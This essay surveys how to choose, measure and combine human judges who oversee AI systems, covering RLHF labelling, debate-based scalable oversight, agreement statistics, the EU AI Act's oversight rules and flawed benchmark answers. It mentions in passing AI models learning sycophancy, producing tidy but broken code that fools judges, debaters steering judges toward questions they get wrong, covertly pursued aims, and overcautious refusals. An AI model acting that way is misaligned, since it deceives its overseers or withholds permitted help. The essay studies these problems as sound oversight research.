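# Choosing and combining human judges who differ in expertise for AI oversight

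## Why it matters who judges an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists largely of people judging whether something an AI system has produced, such as an answer, a computer program or a medical note, is sound, or which of two versions is better. Developers use these judgements to train and test their models, and the organisations that use the models rely on them to catch mistakes. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe human judgement as a critical part of every stage of this work and call its properties "strikingly under-examined".

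An item can pass or fail depending on who judges it, a fact that most theories of oversight leave out. A judge is the person who gives the verdict, and a model in that role is an AI judge. A panel is a group of judges whose verdicts on the same item are combined. Some judges are specialists, with training or proven skill in the subject at hand, and others are novices in it, though they may be capable in other subjects.

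### Four jobs for a judge

Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants train them partly on comparisons. A judge sees two outputs for one request and labels the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which scores outputs, to many of these labels, then trains the chatbot or coding assistant to earn high scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published a list of open problems with this arrangement. AISI's *Cognitive Science* gives the case of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. If those judges keep preferring the tidier of two programs, and the tidier one is often broken, training pushes the model towards tidy but broken programs. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, as a practical example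 of what training on human preferences produces.

Grading an evaluation changes what people believe about a model, not the model itself, so wrong grades make a system seem more or less ready for work than it is. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on real tasks from paid work, specialists in the relevant occupation read a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without knowing which came from a model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet the specialists agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Swapping one qualified grader for another would therefore change the recorded result in almost three out of ten comparisons.

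Once a system is in use, somebody has to audit what it produces. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used a tool that listens to an appointment and drafts the clinic note. Of the 7,545 notes the tool helped create, physicians checked 356 for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias, and rated how badly each error could harm the patient if nobody corrected it. An error that the auditor misses stays in the record for the next doctor to act on. *For the record*, a review of these tools, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review of notes made by speech recognition. But it also warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. An auditor who was not at the appointment has little chance of noticing that an allergy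 was left out.

The fourth job is judging a debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and kept 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. After three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o, the judges ruled on factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A wrong verdict leaves the judge believing something false. If developers also use the verdicts to train the debaters, a wrong verdict rewards the debater that argued for the falsehood.

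### Scalable oversight and its single human

All four jobs get harder as AI systems come to know more than the people checking them. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise such systems. AISI describes the basic idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones where people's judgement is reliable. Debate is one scalable oversight method.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of a long legal contract drafted by a model. Every passage has to be right, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, but paying specialists to read the whole contract for one training label would be far too expensive. In the paper's design, two models debate whether the work is correct, narrowing the dispute until a person has to settle only a small, fixed number of points, however long the contract is. The paper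 proves that the honest side can win under suitable assumptions.

To represent the human judge in the proof, Brown-Cohen and his co-authors use an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns 0 or 1. In the more realistic version of the theory, the answers are random and independent. Asking the same question repeatedly is then like tossing the same coin repeatedly, and enough tosses show which way the coin leans. A real panel may not behave like this. Suppose one judge answers yes to a question 95% of the time and another answers yes 5% of the time. If the protocol picks one of them at random for each query, the oracle answers yes half the time, like a fair coin. However often the question is repeated, the answers will not show that the two judges firmly disagree, even though one of them may be the only person who understands the question.

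Later theory makes weaker assumptions about the judge but still models only one. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assigns the judge a single capability number, κ_J, and assumes that accuracy is a fixed, increasing function of it, Acc_J = f(κ_J). One number cannot describe somebody who is excellent at contract law but hopeless at chemistry. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human mistakes and states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. These rates could well differ from person to person, but the theory takes them as given for each application.

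Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that current protocols assume "a single human can provide a clear and correct judgement" on each piece of a larger question. They give a counterexample from safety research. Researchers may build a deliberately flawed model to experiment on, and someone then has to decide how much the experiment reveals about whether a different, newer model is covertly pursuing aims of its own. Specialists disagree about such questions. Breaking the question into pieces still helps if people judge each piece more reliably than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this holds. They also doubt that choosing and training judges carefully will be enough without better protocols, because human judgement has limits that selection can't remove. That seems right for the hardest questions,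 but choosing judges carefully still matters for the rest, and better protocols will still leave a few final questions for someone to judge.

AISI's statement of the problem is a better starting point for a panel. AISI assumes a model that knows more about the task than the people rating it, outputs whose quality can be known in principle even if nobody can see it at once, and one or more raters, who may report their confidence and may have help from weaker AI systems. It then asks how to design the process so that training on these ratings produces good outputs. Its research questions include whether a rating should count for less when the rater is unsure, or when the rater's confidence has been a poor guide in the past. They also include whether pooling several people's ratings helps, whether it helps more if they talk first, and whether raters should spend more time on each item and rate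 fewer items. The answers depend heavily on how the raters differ.

### Five ways in which judges differ

People who judge AI systems differ most obviously in subject knowledge, which is narrower than their job titles suggest. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examines court judges who review decision-support software's output case by case. They know the law, but Banks finds that overseeing the software is too big a task for them alone.

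Prior beliefs are separate from knowledge. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, judges with mainstream beliefs were right on 64.2% of claims before their debates began, and judges with sceptical beliefs on 62.0%. The two groups hardly differed in accuracy, yet a panel drawn from only one of them could share a leaning that a mixed panel would not. Beliefs also make it harder to measure how well any method helps judges, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) first recorded judges' beliefs and then reported a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

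Attention varies between people, and within one person over a working day. AISI worries about auditors who watch material that is nearly all fine, since people struggle to stay alert for a rare failure. Calibration is the match between a judge's confidence and how often the judge is right. About 80% of the verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives with 80% confidence are correct. Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident overall, most of all when they reported confidence above 80%, which complicates any scheme that gives extra weight to confident votes.

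Unlike the other differences between judges, a difference in values need not mean that either judge has made an error. Two judges can agree on every fact in a chatbot's reply about assisted dying and still disagree about whether the chatbot should have given it.

### Random and systematic error

When a question has a right answer, the value of adding judges depends on the kind of mistakes they make. Random errors vary from verdict to verdict with no pattern, as when a tired reader skips a line, while systematic errors go in the same direction each time.

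Suppose several judges score a report on a 100-point scale. Fluent prose makes every judge 10 points too generous, and each judge's score also varies randomly and independently, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The typical (root-mean-square) error of one judge is √(10² + 15²), or about 18 points. Averaging nine judges' scores divides the random part by √9, from 15 to 5, so the typical error falls to √(10² + 5²), or about 11. With nine hundred judges it would be about 10, and adding more could not bring it below 10 because averaging does not remove the bias they share.

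If half the judges had been 10 points too generous and the other half 10 points too harsh, their biases would have cancelled. Having one judge repeat an evaluation doesn't remove that judge's bias, but adding judges who lean the other way can. A bias that the whole panel shares is more damaging because no other member's bias offsets it.

If three judges each err independently on 20% of items, their majority vote errs on 10.4%. If the same trick fools all three on the same 20%, the majority also errs on 20%, so the second and third judges don't improve accuracy. Most real panels fall between these cases because their errors are correlated, meaning that the judges tend to make mistakes on the same items. Largely for this reason, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, treat the biases of human evaluators as a source of systematic error in oversight.

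*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from AISI, applies the distinction between random and systematic errors to the theory of debate. A debate protocol can deal with noise in the human oracle's answers by repeating the question, but if the oracle is consistently wrong about something, the protocol has to ask about something else. The post proposes assuming that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without knowing which, and letting the debater who attacks a claim overwrite that fraction of the human's answers. A claim that survives is supported by an argument that would hold under any set of errors of that size. The difficulty is deciding which questions to count, because someone who errs on 1% of everyday questions might err on most of the strange ones towards which trained debaters steer.

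Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar hazard in training. Training a model on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch but leaves those they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. A panel that checks a model trained to satisfy people like them will therefore make more errors than its error rate on ordinary material suggests.

### Missed flaws and false alarms

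A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a judge tends to miss flaws or to flag sound items. Sensitivity is the share of flawed items that a judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that the judge passes. For example, three judges might each read the same ten AI-drafted clinic notes, four with a serious error and six without.

| Judge | Flawed notes flagged (of 4) | Sound notes passed (of 6) | Correct verdicts (of 10) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
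|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 75% | 83% |
| B | 2 | 6 | 8 | 50% | 100% |
| C | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0% | 100% |

A and B have the same accuracy but suit different work. Suppose that both keep these rates in a clinic where 10 notes in every 1,000 contain a serious error. A will catch seven or eight of the ten and raise about 165 false alarms. B will catch five and raise none. C, who passes everything without reading it, will be right about 99% of the notes and useless. Whether A or B is the better auditor depends on what a missed error costs compared with a wasted second look. (Ten notes are far too few to rate anybody. One different verdict on a flawed note moves sensitivity by 25 percentage points.)

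### What the law requires of overseers

In the European Union, the choice of overseers is becoming a legal matter. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include those used in listed sensitive areas, such as biometrics, and those built into certain regulated products. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a form that lets its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

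The European Commission's *Article 26* obliges deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 14 mentions competence, training and authority only in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Under that rule, the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with those qualities have separately verified and confirmed it. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

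Article 14 in effect requires a panel of two and a unanimous vote. Suppose each reviewer rejects 90% of wrong matches and confirms 90% of right ones. If their errors are independent, they will both accept a wrong match only 1% of the time and a right match 81% of the time. But if the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, they may both accept a wrong match as often as 10% of the time, no better than one reviewer alone. Separate verification stops one reviewer from copying the other, but it does not make their errors independent.

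As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Providers and deployers already have a milder duty to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy. An organisation that appoints overseers now has about a year before it may have to show that they are competent, and the articles give no method for measuring competence.

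### The order of decisions

Someone setting up a panel has to settle several things, and the order matters because the earlier answers limit the later ones.

1. Does each question have a right answer? If not, accuracy and sensitivity mean nothing for it, and disagreement may be information worth keeping.
2. How good is each judge? Gold questions, whose answers the organiser already knows, can show this, provided they resemble the real work.
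3. What help will the less expert judges get? An AI assistant changes their error rates and can give them all the same blind spot, so the organiser has to measure them again with it.
4. How many judges should there be, and of what mixture? A majority can do worse than its best member, so adding people is not automatically safe.
5. Do all votes count equally, or do some judges carry more weight?
6. Do the judges vote separately or talk first? The organiser can collect separate votes and then hold a discussion, but cannot recover independent votes afterwards.
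7. Which items go to which judge? Specialists' hours are usually the scarcest resource.
8. If the verdicts will train a model, what happens to the split ones? An organiser who stores only the winning label has already decided.

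## Deciding whether the question has a right answer

Combining several people's verdicts makes a panel more accurate only if the question has a right answer. If nine people vote five to four for a chatbot with a neutral tone over one with an excited tone, they have shown what those nine people like, and two more votes would not make the result more correct.

### Facts, professional judgement and taste

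Suppose somebody tells a chatbot that they have missed several doses of an antidepressant and feel hopeless, and the chatbot replies with advice. Whether the reply gives the right dose is a factual question, because a pharmacist can look it up and a judge who contradicts a sound reference is wrong. Whether the reply should have urged the person to ring a crisis line is a matter of professional judgement. Trained people can rule out the bad answers but may still reasonably disagree, and nobody can find out how the same person would have fared with another reply. Whether the reply was too cheerful is a matter of taste.

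One output can thus raise all these kinds of question, so an organiser has to classify each question and not the output as a whole. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, recommends splitting judgements in this way and choosing judges separately for each part. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's comparisons described earlier.)

What disagreement between judges means depends on whether the question has a right answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, which the organiser can fix, and as signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer. Tasks lie on a spectrum between the two, with professional judgement calls somewhere in the middle.

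An organiser can also turn a question of taste into a factual one. "What share of our users would find this reply too cheerful?" has a right answer that a random sample of users can estimate. If five of nine sampled users found it too cheerful, the estimate would be 56%, give or take about 32 percentage points. A sample of a hundred would narrow the margin to about 10 points.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

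Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, tested how far specialists agree on judgement calls. They wrote messages from imaginary users with symptoms of varying severity, and collected 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session on the rating scales, then separately rated every reply without knowing which model had written it. Each of the 1,080 ratings had eight scores from 1 to 5, for factors including empathy, correctness, likelihood of harm and "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of what an AI system can do.

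The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. In the version that Jafari and colleagues used,

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_judges + V_rest).

V_judges is the variance from some judges scoring everything higher than others do, and V_rest is the remaining variance. If the three variances are 1, 1 and 2, the ICC is 1/4. Averaging k judges' scores divides V_judges and V_rest by k, so with three judges the ICC of the average is 1/(1 + 3/3), or 0.5.

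The psychiatrists' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, which is how well a reply reflects back what the user said. Jafari and colleagues class any ICC under 0.40 as poor. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, reviews criticism that such fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks, but these scores are low by any convention.

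Across all factors, the ICC was 0.269 for a single psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of the three. By the same formula, it would take nine similar psychiatrists to reach 0.75 overall and 32 to reach it on boundaries. An average of 32 scores would be stable, but it wouldn't necessarily be right, since it would just average incompatible standards if the psychiatrists were applying them.

Krippendorff's alpha, their second measure, starts from disagreement:

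α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between judges on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to items at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If one judge gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, their squared difference is always 4. Random pairing would match a 4 with a 2 only about half the time, for an average of 2, so alpha is 1 − 4/2, or −1. A negative alpha can therefore come from a constant difference in strictness, even when the judges don't disagree about which replies are better.

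Alpha for boundaries was −0.203. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

Interviews after the scoring revealed the reason. C gave high marks only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. In the task as a whole, A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone, while C looked for attention to the user's culture and circumstances. Expert B, who said of the exercise, "There's no blood test for a good response," cared most about whether the reader would seek help.

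Jafari and colleagues regard the clash over boundaries as an irreducible conflict of norms, but part of it looks reducible. Any careful reader can check whether a reply tells users that it comes from an AI, and the organisation running the chatbot can adopt and publish a policy on whether replies must do so. That leaves the psychiatrists to judge whether the reminder helps patients, a question that evidence may one day help answer.

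Disagreement also varied with the subject. Jafari and colleagues measured it by how far the three scores typically lay from their average. They present suicide and self-harm as the areas with the most disagreement, at 0.598 and 0.566 points, but their figure for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The lowest figure was 0.461, for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference between that figure and the one for suicide is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018), but it is only 0.137 points on a five-point scale.

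The numbers call for caution for two reasons. First, when nearly all the replies are about equally good, V_items is small, so even minor differences between judges produce a low ICC. That may have happened here to some extent, since A and C gave identical scores a third of the time. Second, it is unclear what a high harm score means. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor, yet takes C's high averages for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78) to mean that C saw more danger. If 5 meant safest, C was the most lenient of the three on harm, and the description of C as strict throughout is wrong.

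Three psychiatrists are enough to show that well-trained specialists can differ systematically after shared instruction and give coherent reasons for it, but too few to show how common each philosophy is or to tell a philosophy apart from the habits of the one person who held it. All three trained in the United States. Each rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof and call for other panels to repeat the work. The result does not show how much radiologists or tax lawyers would agree, since many of their questions have answers that somebody can check later.

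### Verdicts with no settled view behind them

Unlike the psychiatrists, some judges have no opinion on the question they are asked. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people who have to give a rating will give one anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training data for AI systems contains many such answers, which they call non-attitudes. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and it may be different next time.

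One person in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, scored the same polite answer to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical replies differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to misreading or confusion, and one to a real but unsettled view. Because they selected the cases for their inconsistency, these figures don't show how common inconsistency is.

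PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, contains pairs of requests that ask for the same thing in different words. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Across three such pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent judges flipped the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five judges for each prompt, first from all the judges and then from only the more consistent or only the less consistent half. Compared with the verdicts from all the judges, 17 prompts flipped with the more consistent half and 11 with the less consistent half. It is unclear whether the 18.6% covers only the 17 prompts or both counts together.

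Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency in this test by how much each person's scores varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, compared with a random selection of that person's scores. Nobody answered the same question twice, so the test didn't measure whether people would repeat their own answers. By this measure, someone who gives every prompt on a theme 100 would look more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild requests from dangerous ones. The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half makes the panel stricter, but not necessarily more accurate. The result does show that the choice of whom to exclude can change many verdicts.

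### Personal background and safety ratings

Some disagreements between judges are related to their backgrounds. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. After dropping 19 people for poor work, they had 104 verdicts on every conversation. Most such projects collect three to five. About 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

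*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Of the 104 judges, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 25 White judges, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black judges. These groups are small, and Homan and colleagues picked the conversation as an illustration. Their analysis of 1,340 conversations found that ethnicity, gender and age act in combination, so a single trait is a poor predictor of a judge's vote. A panel of five drawn at random from these 104 judges would include no Black judge about 28% of the time.

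Aroyo and colleagues also had a safety specialist label each of the 350 conversations, and five others checked the label. The specialists' label differed from the majority label of the 104 raters on 34% of conversations. Only the specialists said unsafe on 30% of conversations, and only the majority did on 4%. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere differences of belief from the effects of mistakes and badly designed questions.

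### Telling error from real difference

A vote count alone can't show why judges disagree. Suppose judges must pick reply A or reply B, and they split evenly. Everyone may be wavering between the two, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody may have a preference and all may be picking at random because the form requires a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no number of anonymous, one-off choices can distinguish these situations.

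Asking the same people again can reveal the firm camps. Let D_diff be the chance that two different judges disagree, and D_same the chance that one judge gives a different answer the second time. Saravanan and colleagues show that

D_diff − D_same = τ/2,

where τ measures lasting differences between judges and runs from 0 to 1. If two judges disagree 40% of the time, and a single judge changes answer 15% of the time, τ is 0.5, and much of the disagreement is lasting. If judges contradict themselves 40% of the time as well, τ is 0 and there are no camps. Adding a "no preference" option shows how many people were choosing only because they had to.

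Some lasting differences between judges are still errors. A judge who learned an outdated dose will repeat the mistake each time, and one who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently rate the wrong quality. A fuller procedure therefore has four steps.

1. Ask the same judge again, in another session or after at least 20 other items, so that memory does not pass for conviction. If the verdict changes for no reason, the judge was careless or had no settled view.
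2. Show the missing fact. If the dispute may turn on something checkable, such as current prescribing guidance, give it to everyone on the panel and take new verdicts. Giving it only to the minority would put pressure on them to conform. A disagreement that disappears was probably an error.
3. Collect reasons, in a sentence or two written before the judges see one another's votes. These show whether people answered the same question. If they did not, the organiser should rewrite it and start again.
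4. Look for stable leanings. A judge who differs from colleagues in the same direction across many similar items, and gives the same kind of reason, probably holds a different standard. Asking about it openly, as Jafari and colleagues did, can confirm this.

Organisers often remove anyone who disagrees too much before deciding whether the question has a right answer. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement, odd timing and repetitive answers as warning signs of an unreliable judge, but inspected the responses by hand before excluding anyone. Without that inspection, the filter would remove judges who sincerely hold minority views along with those who never read the conversation.

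Asking judges some questions again adds little to the cost. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per judge. For 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. That is enough to spot erratic judges but not to diagnose individual questions. By a cautious formula in Saravanan and colleagues' paper, being 95% sure how to treat one question could require about 6,800 repeat pairs, even when its values lie 0.15 from the decision thresholds, so pooling similar questions is more realistic.

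### Three roles for a judge

Once the errors are gone, the organiser has to decide what purpose the remaining differences between judges serve. Coyne distinguishes three roles for judges. In the first, extension, they stand in for designers who lack the time to rule on every case. In the second, evidence, they supply information the designers lack, about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, authority, their decision counts because of whom they represent, much as a legislature's does.

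| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | What a split means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the designers' judgements | Which reply best fits company policy? | Someone has misread the policy |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this dose correct? | Someone is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people here find this offensive? | The percentage is the finding |
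| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | The panel needs a fair rule for deciding |

How to interpret the 34% gap between specialists and the majority in DICES depends on whether the question has a right answer. The specialists came from the staff who write the guidelines for safety ratings. The majority missed unsafe conversations if the task was to extend those guidelines, but its labels were the better guide if the task was to find out what the public considers unsafe.

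Choosing judges for one role and using them in another can defeat the purpose. When OpenAI hired judges to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off. That makes sense if the judges are meant to extend the researchers' own judgment, and the researchers wrote openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A company that hired this way and then said its model reflected the public's values would be misrepresenting its own choices as the public's.

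Coyne would leave matters of style largely to the company, since the chatbot is its product, and refer political controversies to a representative panel. An example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The result is a fact, but Coyne thinks refusing to state it raises a question of democratic legitimacy. The authority role is the hardest to fill. According to Coyne, it requires a representative panel and a company that agrees to be bound by the panel's decisions, and companies seldom agree explicitly.

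### Choosing a jury openly

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to make the choice of judges visible. Software that filters toxic comments usually learns from majority labels, so it reproduces the views of the largest group of labellers. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment. The operator then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, evenly divided among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws juries of labellers who fit that make-up, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages. It also shows each simulated juror's predicted rating.

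Eighteen moderators of online communities composed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors found in the original dataset. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

Those results are from 2022 and cover a single task. A model of each individual judge could reproduce carelessness along with dissent, and later work has tried harder to separate the two. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses judges' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping differences between groups. In tests on synthetic data, it recovered the right labels better than traditional methods did. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking specialists to state their approach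 before they start, so that each rating can be labelled with that approach.

Jury learning makes the operator's choice easy to see, but doesn't make it legitimate. Coyne classes jury learning under authority, yet a jury that a moderator picks by hand is not a random sample of any population. The jurors also haven't seen the comment, and might object to the vote the software assigns to them. The most widely applicable lesson of jury learning is that an organiser can reweigh the panel later only by storing each verdict with the judge's identity, rather than just the totals.

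### One decision from a split panel

Disagreement is most worth keeping when judges apply different standards. Averaging A's 4 and C's 2 on boundaries gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist would defend. The average also hides a policy choice about which errors to risk. Even so, the chatbot has to send one reply, and the organisation has to either release the model or hold it back. Gordon and colleagues make the same point about toxic comments, where no classifier can satisfy every user.

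An organiser can store every verdict with its reasons, then separately apply a decision rule the organisation fixed beforehand. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating strong disagreement as a reason to behave more cautiously or call in a human reviewer. For a tool with a known use, such as a crisis line, they would give more weight to specialists whose approach suits that use.

Too much caution can also harm people, since a chatbot that hands over to a hotline at the slightest doubt may cut off someone who has no other support. The rule for combining verdicts can matter as much as the choice of judges. If three psychiatrists each flag 10% of replies as unsafe, a rule that blocks a reply on any single flag will block between 10% and 30% of them, depending on how far the flags overlap. A majority rule will block between none and 15%. The organisation can calculate both figures from the individual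 verdicts on a trial batch, and read the replies on which the two rules differ, before choosing one.

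## Measuring how good each judge is

When questions have right answers, an organiser can find out which judges tend to get them right. Recruiters can't observe a judge's accuracy directly, so they rely on signs of it, each of which measures something slightly different.

| Sign | What it measures | What it costs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Training in a subject | Little to check, but specialists' time is expensive | A degree covers a wider or different field from the questions |
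| Gold questions | Accuracy on those questions | Writing the questions and settling the answers | The questions may be too easy, or the answers wrong or leaked |
| Consistency on repeated items | Care, and having a settled view | A few per cent more ratings | A judge can repeat the same mistake |
| Agreement with others | Closeness to the other judges | Several verdicts on each item | The one judge who is right looks worst |
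| Stated confidence | How sure the judge feels | A few seconds per item | People can be sure of a common mistake |
| Past record | Accuracy on earlier work | Waiting until the answers are known | Some of it is luck, and the work may have changed |

### What credentials predict

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues released in 2023, directly tests how much credentials matter. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives an accuracy of 65% for specialists with PhD-level training and 34% for non-specialists who could search the web. Guessing would score 25%. The non-specialists were highly trained in other fields, spent over 35 minutes on a typical question and could earn large bonuses for right answers. Their effort and general ability evidently did little to make up for not knowing the subject.

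Artificial Analysis reports these figures for Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, but they describe the full collection. Specialists should score higher than 65% on Diamond, because Rein and colleagues chose its questions partly because specialists had answered them correctly. On the full collection, specialists' answers differed from the official ones on about 35% of questions. In about a quarter of those cases, the specialist's comments acknowledged a mistake. In the rest, which make up about 26% of all questions, either the specialist or the official answer may have been wrong.

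Credentials are less useful for predicting whether two qualified people will reach the same verdict. The graders in GDPval, the test of models on paid work, came from a pool of professionals averaging 14 years' experience, and they agreed 71% of the time. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, relies on physicians' judgements, and its developers found that physicians often disagree on complex topics. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies disagreed even more.

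Agreement is also a poor substitute for accuracy. Suppose two judges choose between two options, one of which is right. If each judge is right 82.4% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 71% of items (0.824² + 0.176²). Two judges who are each right only 60% of the time also agree on 71% if they are both wrong on about a quarter of the items. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate accuracy from a larger set of votes, but they require assumptions about shared mistakes.

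### When the official answers are wrong

Gold questions avoid this problem only if their answers are right. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam is a test of 2,500 academic questions for AI models, and nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to it. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and admitted only questions that leading models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then checked the questions against the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

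Outsiders soon found errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported an analysis in which FutureHouse, a research organisation, compared the answers with published literature. A later peer review of biology, chemistry and health questions found expert disagreement of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. Some dissenters had missed something that a colleague knew, such as a decades-old paper. The organisers estimated 15.4% for the whole public set, after students from leading US universities tried to solve samples of 200 questions. Samples of that size have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

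In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 73% that were revised or classed as uncertain had wrong answers. Some revisions changed only the explanation, and about half of the answers to questions that failed the first check were still valid.

One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 100%, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is right in theory. But the original answer described something that can happen in practice, so a good engineer might have been marked wrong under either answer.

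GPT-5.2's accuracy on text-only questions rose from 14% to 52% after their wording or answers were corrected. Specialists made the final decisions, but AI models had helped find the errors and propose corrections, so part of the rise could reflect answers that models tend to favour.

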